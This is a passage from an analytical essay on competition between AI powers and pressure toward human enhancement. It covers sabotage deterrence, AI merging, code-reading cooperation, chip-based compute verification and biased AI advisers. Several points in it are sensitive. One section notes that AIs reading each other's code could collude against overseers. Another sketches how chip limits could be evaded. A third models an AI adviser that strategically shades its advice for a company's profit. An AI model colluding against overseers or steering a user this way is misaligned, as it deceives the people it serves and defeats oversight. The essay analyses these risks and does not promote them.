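An AI that raised both sides from 1% to 10% would be a disaster for defenders, but a much better one that raised both to 99.9% would leave them safer than they were at the start. The table leaves out the delay between finding a weakness and fixing it. Hospitals or power companies may take months to install a repair that an attacker can study on the first day. The table also leaves out developers' ability to search their own code before release, when attackers have no access to it, and the possibility that the number of weaknesses will grow as people write more software.

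It's not clear that every kind of weapon follows this pattern. More investment in biology might produce new pathogens faster than anyone could produce and distribute vaccines. Some analysts also worry that AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence. This disagreement matters because strong defences would ease the commitment problem, since a side that could hold out after falling behind has less reason to attack beforehand.

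### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argued that states competing over AI may end up deterring one another much as the nuclear powers do. Under this arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if one state tries to seize AI supremacy, its rivals threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

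In a short statement for TIME, the three authors suggest that if Beijing were about to reach self-improving superintelligence, Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. They expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to react similarly to an American project. The full paper also covers milder measures, such as covertly sabotaging a training run, and harsher ones, up to physical attacks on data centres.

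The threatened act comes at a different moment than in nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss. Sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, when the evidence may still be ambiguous. Each side therefore needs to observe several things:

- It has to know where its rivals' main projects are, and how close they are to superintelligence.
- It has to know which activities will provoke sabotage, so that it can avoid them.
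- It has to believe that its rivals are able and willing to carry out the threat.
- After an act of sabotage, the saboteur has to be able to tell whether it worked.

Rivals' chance of stopping a project is the product of their chances of success at each stage. Suppose a state values supremacy at 100, restraint at 20 and a sabotaged project at 0. It will hold back only if it thinks its rivals would stop at least 80% of attempts. If it expects them to detect 90% of projects and disable 80% of those they detect, it expects them to stop only 72%, so it will go ahead.

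The critics mostly attack these conditions. One of Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's main points in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) is that AI progress is much harder to see than a missile launch. A rival might cross the line with a better algorithm that leaves no trace outside the building. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence and concluded that it needs changes to meet them, including a clearer line, set early enough to leave time to act. Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also questioned whether the arrangement would be stable. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme, and physical strikes would bring back the problem of attacking a nuclear power.

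The threat of sabotage might also make projects harder to watch, because a state that expects it has a reason to hide its data centres, spread its computing over many sites and finish quickly. And since sabotage is a less risky way to fight early, it may tempt a declining side that would never start an open war.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which defends MAIM largely by comparing it with the alternatives. The TIME statement already contained part of this reply. It predicts that MAIM will become the "default regime" as states recognize the danger, so governments can only prepare for it, and it recommends better surveillance of rival projects and more capacity for cyberattacks. This is a fair answer to critics who think the threats themselves are avoidable, but a weaker one to those who doubt the threats would work, since states can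 have every motive for sabotage and still be bad at it.

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would preserve a multipolar world only for as long as every state stopped short of superintelligence. It would help much less in a world where several superintelligent systems already exist, because it depends on states not having built them.

### Merging

AI systems in that position might be able to merge by combining their goals, an option human rivals have never had. In a 2019 LessWrong post about how easily AIs could coordinate, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that such mergers were possible. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also discusses AI systems adopting a joint goal.

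Suppose two AIs have 100 units of resources between them. A war would destroy 20 units, and the first AI would win the rest with probability 0.6, so it can expect 48 units from fighting and its rival can expect 32. Both do better if they instead build a joint successor that spends 60 units on the first AI's goal and 40 on the second's.

They could write the successor's goal as a weighted sum:

joint goal = 0.6 × first AI's goal + 0.4 × second AI's goal

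The formula's result depends on how the AIs value extra resources. If each AI wants as many units as possible, a successor that maximises this sum will devote all resources to the first AI's goal, because a unit is worth 0.6 there and only 0.4 when used for the second AI's goal. The second AI would never agree to that. If each extra unit matters less to them than the last (say, if satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources), the same sum produces a 60:40 split. The two AIs would have to settle the formula before they merged, because neither would exist afterwards to object.

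A merger would solve the commitment problem. In the ten-period example, the two sides could build a joint successor in the first period and instruct it to give each side five units. Shifts in the balance of power would then not threaten the deal, because there would no longer be a rising side that might break its word. The two sides could inspect the new system together and transfer control in small steps, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any one step.

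Dai also expects AI to favour very large organisations. In another post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), he argues that firms can only grow so large, partly because the people in them want different things. AI systems with the same values wouldn't have this problem, so a single organisation could run an entire economy more efficiently than competing firms do today. A country that allowed this might outgrow one that broke up its monopolies. If he's right, rivals would have a reason to combine even without fear of war.

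All of this assumes that an AI has a definite goal it can write as a formula. Today's systems are trained networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can work out a goal by inspecting them. Merging may be especially hard for the AIs that are best for people. An AI that defers to human judgement has no fixed goal to contribute to a merger, because people keep changing their minds and often can't say what they want. Dai worries that such systems would be at a disadvantage against AIs that could merge freely.

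### Cooperation by reading code

Could AIs cooperate without merging? The usual test is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs it looks like this, with the first player's result given first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

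In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating. Two AIs, each deciding whether to launch a surprise attack on the other, could be in this position.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz modifies the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, even though they play only once and no court enforces the agreement.

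The trick is fragile because it requires an exact copy. It fails if the other program has one extra space in its code, even if the two programs behave identically. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate too, so the code doesn't have to match. Reading each other's code still doesn't guarantee a good result. If both players submit "always defect", neither gains by switching alone. An AI would also need to be sure that the code it had read was the code its rival was running. The ability to read each other's code would also make it easier for AI systems to collude against the people who oversee them.

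### Who gets a share of the bargain

A binding merger of all the rivals would itself be a singleton, because one agency would have the final say. Three companies might keep three brand names, but a woman who asked their three systems about a memory implant would effectively get one opinion, because the systems would share one goal.

The bargain would also determine whose interests count. Each party's weight in the weighted sum reflects what it could have won by fighting. Someone who could neither fight nor withhold anything would have a weight of zero, and the successor would spend resources on her only if that served somebody else's goal. It might put the land she lives on to another use even if harming her was never one of its goals.

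She could still have a share if one of the merging AIs was aligned with her, because its goal would include her interests. Her share would be limited by that AI's weight in the merged goal. If the AI had a weight of 0.1 and cared equally about a billion users, she would have one ten-billionth of the total, which could be plenty in a rich enough world. Before a merger, people can correct an AI that has misunderstood them, but a later correction would change the terms of the bargain, and the other parties would have had good reason to make that impossible.

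### Checking that rivals keep an agreement

Rivals who don't want to merge could agree to limit their AI development instead. For example, the United States and China might agree that neither will train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Each would then need to know that the other was keeping to the limit, ideally without either revealing its secrets.

Hardware-enabled guarantees are one proposed solution. The idea is to build the checks into the chips that train AI models. James Petrie and colleagues describe a flexible version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), and the basic process would go roughly as follows:

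1. The manufacturer puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, secure processor. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its keys or the chip stops working.
2. The secure processor monitors what the AI chip does, such as how many operations it performs and which other chips it exchanges data with.
3. It signs a short report with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature. The report might confirm that a training run stayed under the limit without revealing the model or its data.
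4. The processor can also enforce a rule directly, by refusing to continue once a run reaches the limit. The parties can update the rules later if enough of them approve.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a related method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors could later check whether the developer's account of the training run matched the snapshots.

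Such a guarantee covers only the chips that have it, so a cheat would look for chips without it. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, and one chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A secret run of 90 days would need about 32,000 chips without the safeguard, and their electricity use would make them hard to hide. But 3,200 chips could do the same work in 900 days. A fixed limit would also restrict less each year as algorithms improved. And a government with its own laboratories could spend years trying to break into a chip it physically possesses.

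Such guarantees could still make a multipolar world more stable without stopping every violation. If they make cheating take years instead of weeks, power would shift gradually, giving the other side time to notice and renegotiate.

### What restraint has produced so far

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

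On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust exemption to coordinate their pace, but Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements.

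At the end of September, the companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves at a White House meeting. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes the situation eleven weeks after Amodei's essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

Most of the changes have been inside the companies. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to safety and alignment. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model and using it for capabilities research on the next one. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, asks for legislation that would make a wait like this compulsory, and La Nación gives the proposed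 length as 60 to 90 days. The gap between 14 and 60 days may roughly indicate how much less a company will do while its rivals are free to continue.

OpenAI has let in outsiders to check its work, the nearest thing companies have to arms inspections. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. He makes a similar complaint about the laboratories in general in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They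 have trade secrets to protect, so full access is burdensome and awkward for them even if they have nothing else to hide.

The companies now want governments to bind all of them at once. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each laboratory proving that its safeguards work before it crosses the next threshold. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups can. His point about cost is fair, but it would apply less to a rule that covered only the few projects near the frontier. Exempting everyone else would also be risky, because people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards.

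A law in one country would still not bind its foreign rivals. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states might get ahead. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September. Days later they announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their announcements, printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the United States calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting is due by November.

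Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the summit he said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without a human involved. The agreement would reduce the danger of an automated war if both militaries stick to it. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement also places no limit on how powerful either side's AI may become.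 The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports pledges of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, American chipmakers won't be able to supply hardware-enabled guarantees for both sides. Chinese manufacturers would have to build them into their chips too, and each government would need a way to inspect the other's chips.

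## Would competition push people to upgrade themselves?

Many people at AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did the same. Someone considering a change to her own brain could face similar pressure. A woman offered a memory implant may not want it, but if her colleagues accept theirs and she refuses, she could miss out on the next promotion.

### A game with one upgrade

Suppose two people compete for the same clients, and each can buy an upgrade. It costs 2, counting money, surgery and recovery, and it takes clients worth 3 from the rival. The results look like this, with the first person's result given first:

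| | Second declines | Second upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| First declines | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| First upgrades | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each person does better by upgrading, whatever her rival does. If the rival declines, she gets 1 instead of 0, and if the rival upgrades, she gets −2 instead of −3. So both upgrade and end up at −2, although they could have stayed at 0. The upgrade is a purely positional good, worth having only if other people don't have it.

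Real upgrades probably also have some benefit of their own, *b*, which adds to the result of anyone who upgrades. If both upgrade, each gets *b* − 2, so mutual upgrading is worthwhile once *b* exceeds 2.

But people will often upgrade even when *b* is below 2. Upgrading improves a person's own result by 1 + *b* whatever her rival does, so she'll upgrade whenever *b* is above −1. When *b* is between −1 and 2, competition leads both people to buy an upgrade that leaves them worse off than if neither had. For example, when *b* is −0.5, she gets the implant even though it does her slight harm, perhaps through regular headaches.

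Many upgrades are hardly positional. If a treatment made someone much less likely than normal to get heart disease, her neighbours would lose almost nothing. Some upgrades even help other people. Erler and Müller count COVID-19 vaccines as "therapeutic enhancements", because they protect health by giving people an immunity that they don't normally have. Suppose two people can each buy an immunity upgrade that costs 2 and is worth 1.5 to the buyer and 1.5 to the other person, whom the buyer would otherwise infect. Each would lose 0.5 by buying it, so neither does, although both would gain 1 if they both bought it. A government that banned all enhancements to stop positional races would also block upgrades like this one, which people already buy too rarely.

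### Sparrow's enhanced rat race

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) that even upgrades with large benefits of their own could start a damaging race, because they would go out of date. He assumes enhancements will improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that a state-of-the-art upgrade looks clunky within five years and embarrassing within ten.

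If enhancements kept improving, someone who upgraded at 20 would be ahead for only a few years, and would spend the rest of her working life competing with younger people who had better versions. Sparrow estimates that people today are at their peak relative to others for perhaps 20 to 30 years, and thinks this could shrink to two or three. Longer lives would make this worse, because the extra years would come after the peak.

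She could avoid the problem if she could replace her upgrade, as she might a pill or a powered exoskeleton. Several of the most powerful enhancements would be much harder to replace. Parents can choose a child's genes only once. A neural implant might work well only if the brain learns to use it in early childhood, which is why doctors fit cochlear implants in deaf children as early as they can. In adults, implant surgery can leave scar tissue that prevents a later implant.

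An obsolete upgrade could also be worse than none. Sparrow imagines a child who never learns to read because her implant gives her direct access to the internet. The manufacturer then goes out of business, and she can't get batteries for the implant. A government could offer everyone free upgrades, but it would have to upgrade the whole population every few years to prevent obsolescence.

This argument has a gap, though, because a woman who loses to her juniors at 50 probably won against her seniors at 22, so the gains and losses in position could roughly cancel over a lifetime. Whether everyone ends up worse off depends on the harms that don't cancel. Sparrow describes several, including frantic work during a person's few competitive years, large inequalities between people born only a few years apart, and lifelong regret at not having waited for a better enhancement. These harms seem real,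 but they're hard to weigh against a benefit like ten extra years of good health.

Enhanced people might also produce enough wealth to compensate those with older upgrades. Sparrow accepts that this could leave them materially better off, but doubts it would make them happier. He argues that once people's basic needs are met, they care at least as much about their relative position as their absolute wealth. He acknowledges that economists still dispute the evidence on income and happiness.

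Sparrow argues that people could reasonably want a ban on upgrades they can't replace, even though each would take one if it were available. He doesn't recommend banning any particular enhancement. Governments could enforce a ban by refusing to fund the research and by regulating the surgeons and engineers who install implants. Those measures would work less well on patients who could fly to a clinic abroad.

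### When people can copy themselves

Competition could change people much more if they became uploads, who could copy and alter themselves at will. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this might go badly.

In the first scenario, uploads outsource parts of their thinking to specialist modules. An upload pays to use an arithmetic module for her accounts, then a language module, and eventually one that manages her personal life. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they earn more. Bostrom compares uploads who insist on doing their own thinking to people who knit their own cardigans, and he expects more efficient rivals to outcompete them. The remaining collections of modules might not be conscious, in which case they could run a rich and technologically advanced economy that benefits nobody.

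In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. People enjoy music, friendship and sport because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. An upload that gave up these pleasures for constant repetitive work might earn more and make more copies of itself.

Humans have avoided this fate so far partly because they reproduce slowly and most don't try to have as many children as they can. Average income rises as long as the economy grows faster than the population. A population of uploads that doubled every week would be about 4.5 quadrillion (2⁵²) times as large after a year, and no economy could grow that fast. Incomes would fall until most uploads could barely pay for the hardware they ran on, and an upload that took time off for a hobby might not earn enough to keep running.

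Art and humour might survive if they signalled useful qualities in whoever produced them, as a peacock's tail signals its owner's health. Bostrom doubts that this would save them, because an auditor might be able to inspect an upload's mind directly, which would probably be easier than judging it by its art or humour.

Losing such a competition doesn't have to mean extinction. Suppose people who keep their hobbies start with 90% of the world's wealth and increase it by 2% a year, while their single-minded rivals start with 10% and increase it by 4%. After 300 years the hobbyists own less than 3% of the total, but they are about 380 times as rich as when they started. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the rivals would be using resources that could have supported far more worthwhile lives. It would be much milder for the hobbyists themselves, provided nobody took their property.

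One way to prevent these outcomes is to stop single-minded agents from ever arising, but that might require a ban on all enhancement and experiment, and some people alive today would happily choose constant work. Bostrom prefers to change the incentives. An authority could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay whole and enjoy their lives. Uploads would still use specialist modules where they helped most. A country that did this alone would produce less than its rivals, and Bostrom expects them to displace it in the long run. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

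The argument assumes that minds that give up consciousness or enjoyment would be more productive, and that greater productivity would eventually let them displace everyone else. Bostrom doesn't claim that his scenarios are likely, and he says we have no strong reason to accept or reject the idea that evolution leads to them by default. He also warns that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

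The economist Robin Hanson takes a more favourable view of a world of competing uploads. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines that uploads, which he calls ems, arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. Employers copy the few hundred people who work best. Competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running an em, and most ems work for most of their waking hours. But they remain recognisably human, with friends and love affairs, and spend their free time in comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger or disease. Hanson thinks they would mostly find their lives worth living. Ordinary people could no longer earn a living by working, though those with investments might do very well as the economy grew.

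Hanson and Bostrom disagree in part because they differ on how far anyone could redesign an upload. Hanson assumes that engineers could run a copy of a brain long before they understood it well enough to split it into parts. If he's right, Bostrom's trade in separate mental modules would have to wait, and the most competitive minds would still be whole human ones. Those minds might not be happy. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that digital minds might evolve to feel more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. An employer would have no commercial reason to prefer the joyful ones if both got the same amount done.

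### What could stop the race

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years of this, nearly everyone farmed.

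He identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future:

- A world government could forbid practices that give their users an advantage but that people don't want.
- Rivals could coordinate strongly enough to hold one another to a common limit without a government above them.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors and still survive.

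If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives these three steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 0.15. At 0.2 each, the minimum would be 0.008, but such low numbers would be hard to justify at every step. If countries had failed to form a world government, it might well be because they find it hard to agree on anything, which would also make strong coordination less likely.

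Some groups do coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and then moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They monitored the system themselves, which was probably manageable because anyone can see a boat in the wrong place. It's much harder to tell whether a job applicant's parents selected her as an embryo.

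Assadi also discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should pay a deposit, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. The same idea works in the upgrade game. With *b* at zero, upgrading always improves a person's own result by 1, so a deposit slightly larger than 1 would stop both players from upgrading. They would still need someone to hold the deposits and a reliable way to find out who had upgraded.

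Very different countries have adopted similar restrictions on human cloning, which Assadi cites as a sign that they may be converging even without a world government. That is somewhat encouraging, but cloning is easy for a state to give up because a clone is a baby who won't be of economic or military use for about twenty years. States would find it much harder to give up an implant that made every engineer 10% more productive next year.

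A strong defence would protect a country less from pressure to enhance its people than from conquest. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, who could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. A country that rejected brain implants might be just as safe from invasion, but its firms could lose customers to firms abroad with enhanced staff. It could keep its way of life only if its citizens accepted being poorer than their neighbours.

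A singleton would have far more options. In the game with *b* at zero, a tax slightly above 1 on every upgrade would have the same effect as the deposit. A single country could introduce that tax too, but if the other player lived abroad and paid nothing, the taxed player would be left with −3 while her rival got 1. A singleton could tax them both. It could also subsidise the immunity upgrade that nobody would buy alone, or release new versions of an implant only once every thirty years. Sparrow thinks people might accept obsolescence if they could enjoy an upgrade for three or four decades first.

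The same powers would let a singleton impose its own view of what is good for people. It might ban an implant with *b* at 5 because its rulers found the idea distasteful, or require one with *b* at −5 because enhanced citizens were easier to govern. Under rival powers, the woman offered the implant could move to a country with different rules. Moving would help her more if she wanted a forbidden implant than if she wanted to avoid the pressure to get one, because even in a country that banned implants, she could still be competing with people who had them.

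### Enhancement technology in late 2026

The best-known brain implant, made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, is still a treatment in clinical trials. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that provides the main evidence for approving a device.

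Neuralink calls the trial the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States, but hasn't said how many people will take part or how long it will last. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, and that the device doesn't cure paralysis or restore movement. The company says it has now worked with more than 30 participants. Santhosh (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*, writes that it had 21 in January, when it also reported no serious device-related adverse events.

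Neuralink's implant is still far from enhancing a healthy person, judging by the company's own performance figures. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French enthusiast magazine's summary of the company's announcements, says that someone with working hands transmits 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Several participants have reached that range with the implant, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. This is a huge gain for people who can't move their hands, but a healthy office worker would undergo brain surgery for roughly the same performance she already gets from a mouse.

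The line between treatment and enhancement is still blurred in these trials. Erler and Müller suggest that such implants may count as therapeutic enhancements because they let patients use a computer again by controlling it with thought alone, which healthy people cannot do. But this ability gives patients no advantage if other people can do the same job just as well by hand.

Healthy people already use brain devices worn outside the skull, sometimes under pressure. Some Chinese schools have tried out a BrainCo headband meant to measure pupils' attention, although critics question whether it works. The American and Chinese armed forces are reportedly considering brain-computer interfaces for silent communication and faster decisions. Erler and Müller think pressure to accept risky devices may be a particular problem in the military, where people have to obey orders. They consider pressure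 on civilians to get invasive implants less relevant for the foreseeable future.

Embryo selection is further along as an enhancement, though its effects are small. In October 2024, The Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics, an American start-up, was offering to help couples choose among their embryos partly by predicted IQ. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that selection with the genetic predictors of the time would yield an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points over a couple's average embryo. The gain would grow with better predictors, but only slowly with more embryos.

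Gene editing has produced very little human enhancement. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A resistance that most people lack would count as an enhancement. Other scientists widely condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. In 2025 American doctors treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by designing a gene-editing therapy for his particular mutation, but this was a treatment rather than an enhancement. Raising intelligence this way would be much harder, because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect.

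### Could enhanced people keep pace with AI?

Musk wants brain implants to do much more than treat paralysis. According to Erler and Müller, he thinks continued progress in AI will make people obsolete unless they radically enhance themselves by merging with it. If merging could work, competition with AI might give people a better reason to upgrade themselves than competition with one another.

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) compares a brain-computer interface with extra brain tissue grown from stem cells to see which could keep up with AI. He assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially and that people adopt only as much enhancement as they need to stay competitive.

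In Kitamura's model, a brain-computer interface alone eventually falls behind. He requires that a person's own brain do the processing that makes her consent genuine. However powerful the computer is, her brain has a fixed capacity for handling what passes between them, which limits the decisions she can properly call her own. Extra brain tissue would raise this limit, but he assumes that adding more would put her sense of identity at greater risk. He therefore favours combining the two, so that the computer does part of the work and she needs less new tissue.

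Kitamura's model understates how hard it would be to keep pace, because it assumes that engineers can add tissue without limit. Suppose AI matches an ordinary person today and its ability doubles every year. To keep up after ten years, she would need 1,024 times her natural capacity. If new tissue supplied half of the increase and worked as well per kilogram as her own brain, she would need about 700 kilograms. Her original brain would supply less than a thousandth of the whole system's capacity, and it's not obvious that she would be the one keeping pace.

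Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI research, argue that people could not be enhanced quickly enough to keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, they say, but nobody could have built one in time to compete with the Model T, even with a twenty-year head start.

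They also point out that people can already get information from the internet into their brains quickly by reading it on a screen. To do better, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to what its owner already believes and can do, and scientists don't yet know how the brain stores either. If scientists began to find out, AI researchers might be able to use the partial discovery before anyone had built the implant. Even if a person could control ten computers at once with her mind, an AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

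The comparison with horses could mislead because cars did nothing to improve horses, whereas advanced AI might do most of the research on human enhancement. But the same AI could work on its own successors, and it could probably test a new program much sooner than surgeons could test a new implant. Embryo selection is slower still, since a child selected in 2026 won't finish university until the late 2040s. A pause in AI development would give people more time, though probably not enough to overtake a system that could resume improving as soon as the pause ended.

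Yudkowsky and Soares still support enhancing human intelligence. They hope smarter people might find a way out of the danger from AI, and finding one would not require them to match a superintelligence.

AI might even reduce the pressure on people to upgrade. Many professionals could get most of the benefit of a memory implant from an AI assistant on an ordinary computer, and could let the assistant do even more of the competing for them, as long as it kept pursuing what they wanted. Suppose a person with such an assistant but no implant loses only 1 to an upgraded rival instead of 3. Upgrading is then worthwhile only if *b* is above 1, which rules out implants that do their owners no good in themselves. The range of *b* in which competition leads people into a harmful race shrinks from between −1 and 2 to between 1 and 2.

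## Whom could a person ask about an upgrade?

Someone under pressure to upgrade still has to work out which upgrades are worth having, and she will probably ask an AI. The woman offered a memory implant can ask three different AIs. How much she learns depends on their goals and on whether she can check their answers.

### A single adviser

Suppose the implant suits 30% of patients like her. Accepting it is worth 1 to her if it suits her and −1 if it doesn't, and declining is worth 0. Without advice she should decline, because accepting would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. An adviser that could tell whether the implant suited her, and wanted only what was best for her, would raise her average result to 0.3.

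Now suppose her only adviser, the "booster", also cares about the implant's maker. The booster values her benefit plus twice the maker's profit, and the maker earns 1 if she accepts. Her acceptance is worth 1 + 2 = 3 to the booster if the implant suits her and −1 + 2 = 1 if it doesn't, so the booster always wants her to accept.

If the booster recommended the implant to everyone, its advice would carry no information and she would decline. It does better by being partly honest, recommending the implant to every patient it suits (30% of the total) and to three-sevenths of the others (another 30%). A recommendation then means a 50% chance that the implant suits her, which is just enough for her to accept. She accepts 60% of the time, and her average result is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The advice is worth nothing to her, even though she understands the booster's motives perfectly and discounts its advice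 correctly.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) worked out in *Bayesian Persuasion* when someone can gain by choosing what to reveal in this way. The example assumes that the adviser fixes its policy in advance and sticks to it, which is roughly what a developer does when it trains and releases a model. An adviser that could decide case by case would recommend the implant every time, so she would ignore its advice.

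She also needs to know how biased her adviser is toward the maker. If it added only half of the maker's profit to her benefit, it would value an unsuitable implant at −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. It would then advise her to decline, and she could safely follow its advice. But if she has nothing to compare its answers with, she may not be able to tell whether its bias is small enough to be harmless.

### Claims she can check

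Rival advisers might expose the booster. In slides for a talk called *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica note that a long tradition in political and legal thought holds that competition between persuaders informs people. Their examples are rules on media ownership, First Amendment law and adversarial trials. Economists have found that this is true only under certain conditions, and one of the most important factors is whether advisers can lie.

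*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advisers whose claims the listener can verify. Such advisers can stay silent but can't lie undetected, and even one biased adviser may then reveal everything. Suppose the booster knows the implant's complication rate, which is 1%, 2% or 3%, and can prove it. If the rate is 1%, the booster will say so. The woman can therefore take silence to mean at least 2%, which gives the booster a reason to disclose a rate of 2% as well, and silence can then only mean 3%.

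This reasoning requires her to know that the booster has the figure and that it leans towards the maker. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advisers isn't generally enough to protect someone who knows less or reasons less carefully. Two advisers that promote different implants could both keep quiet about a risk that all implants share, and she might never think to ask about it.

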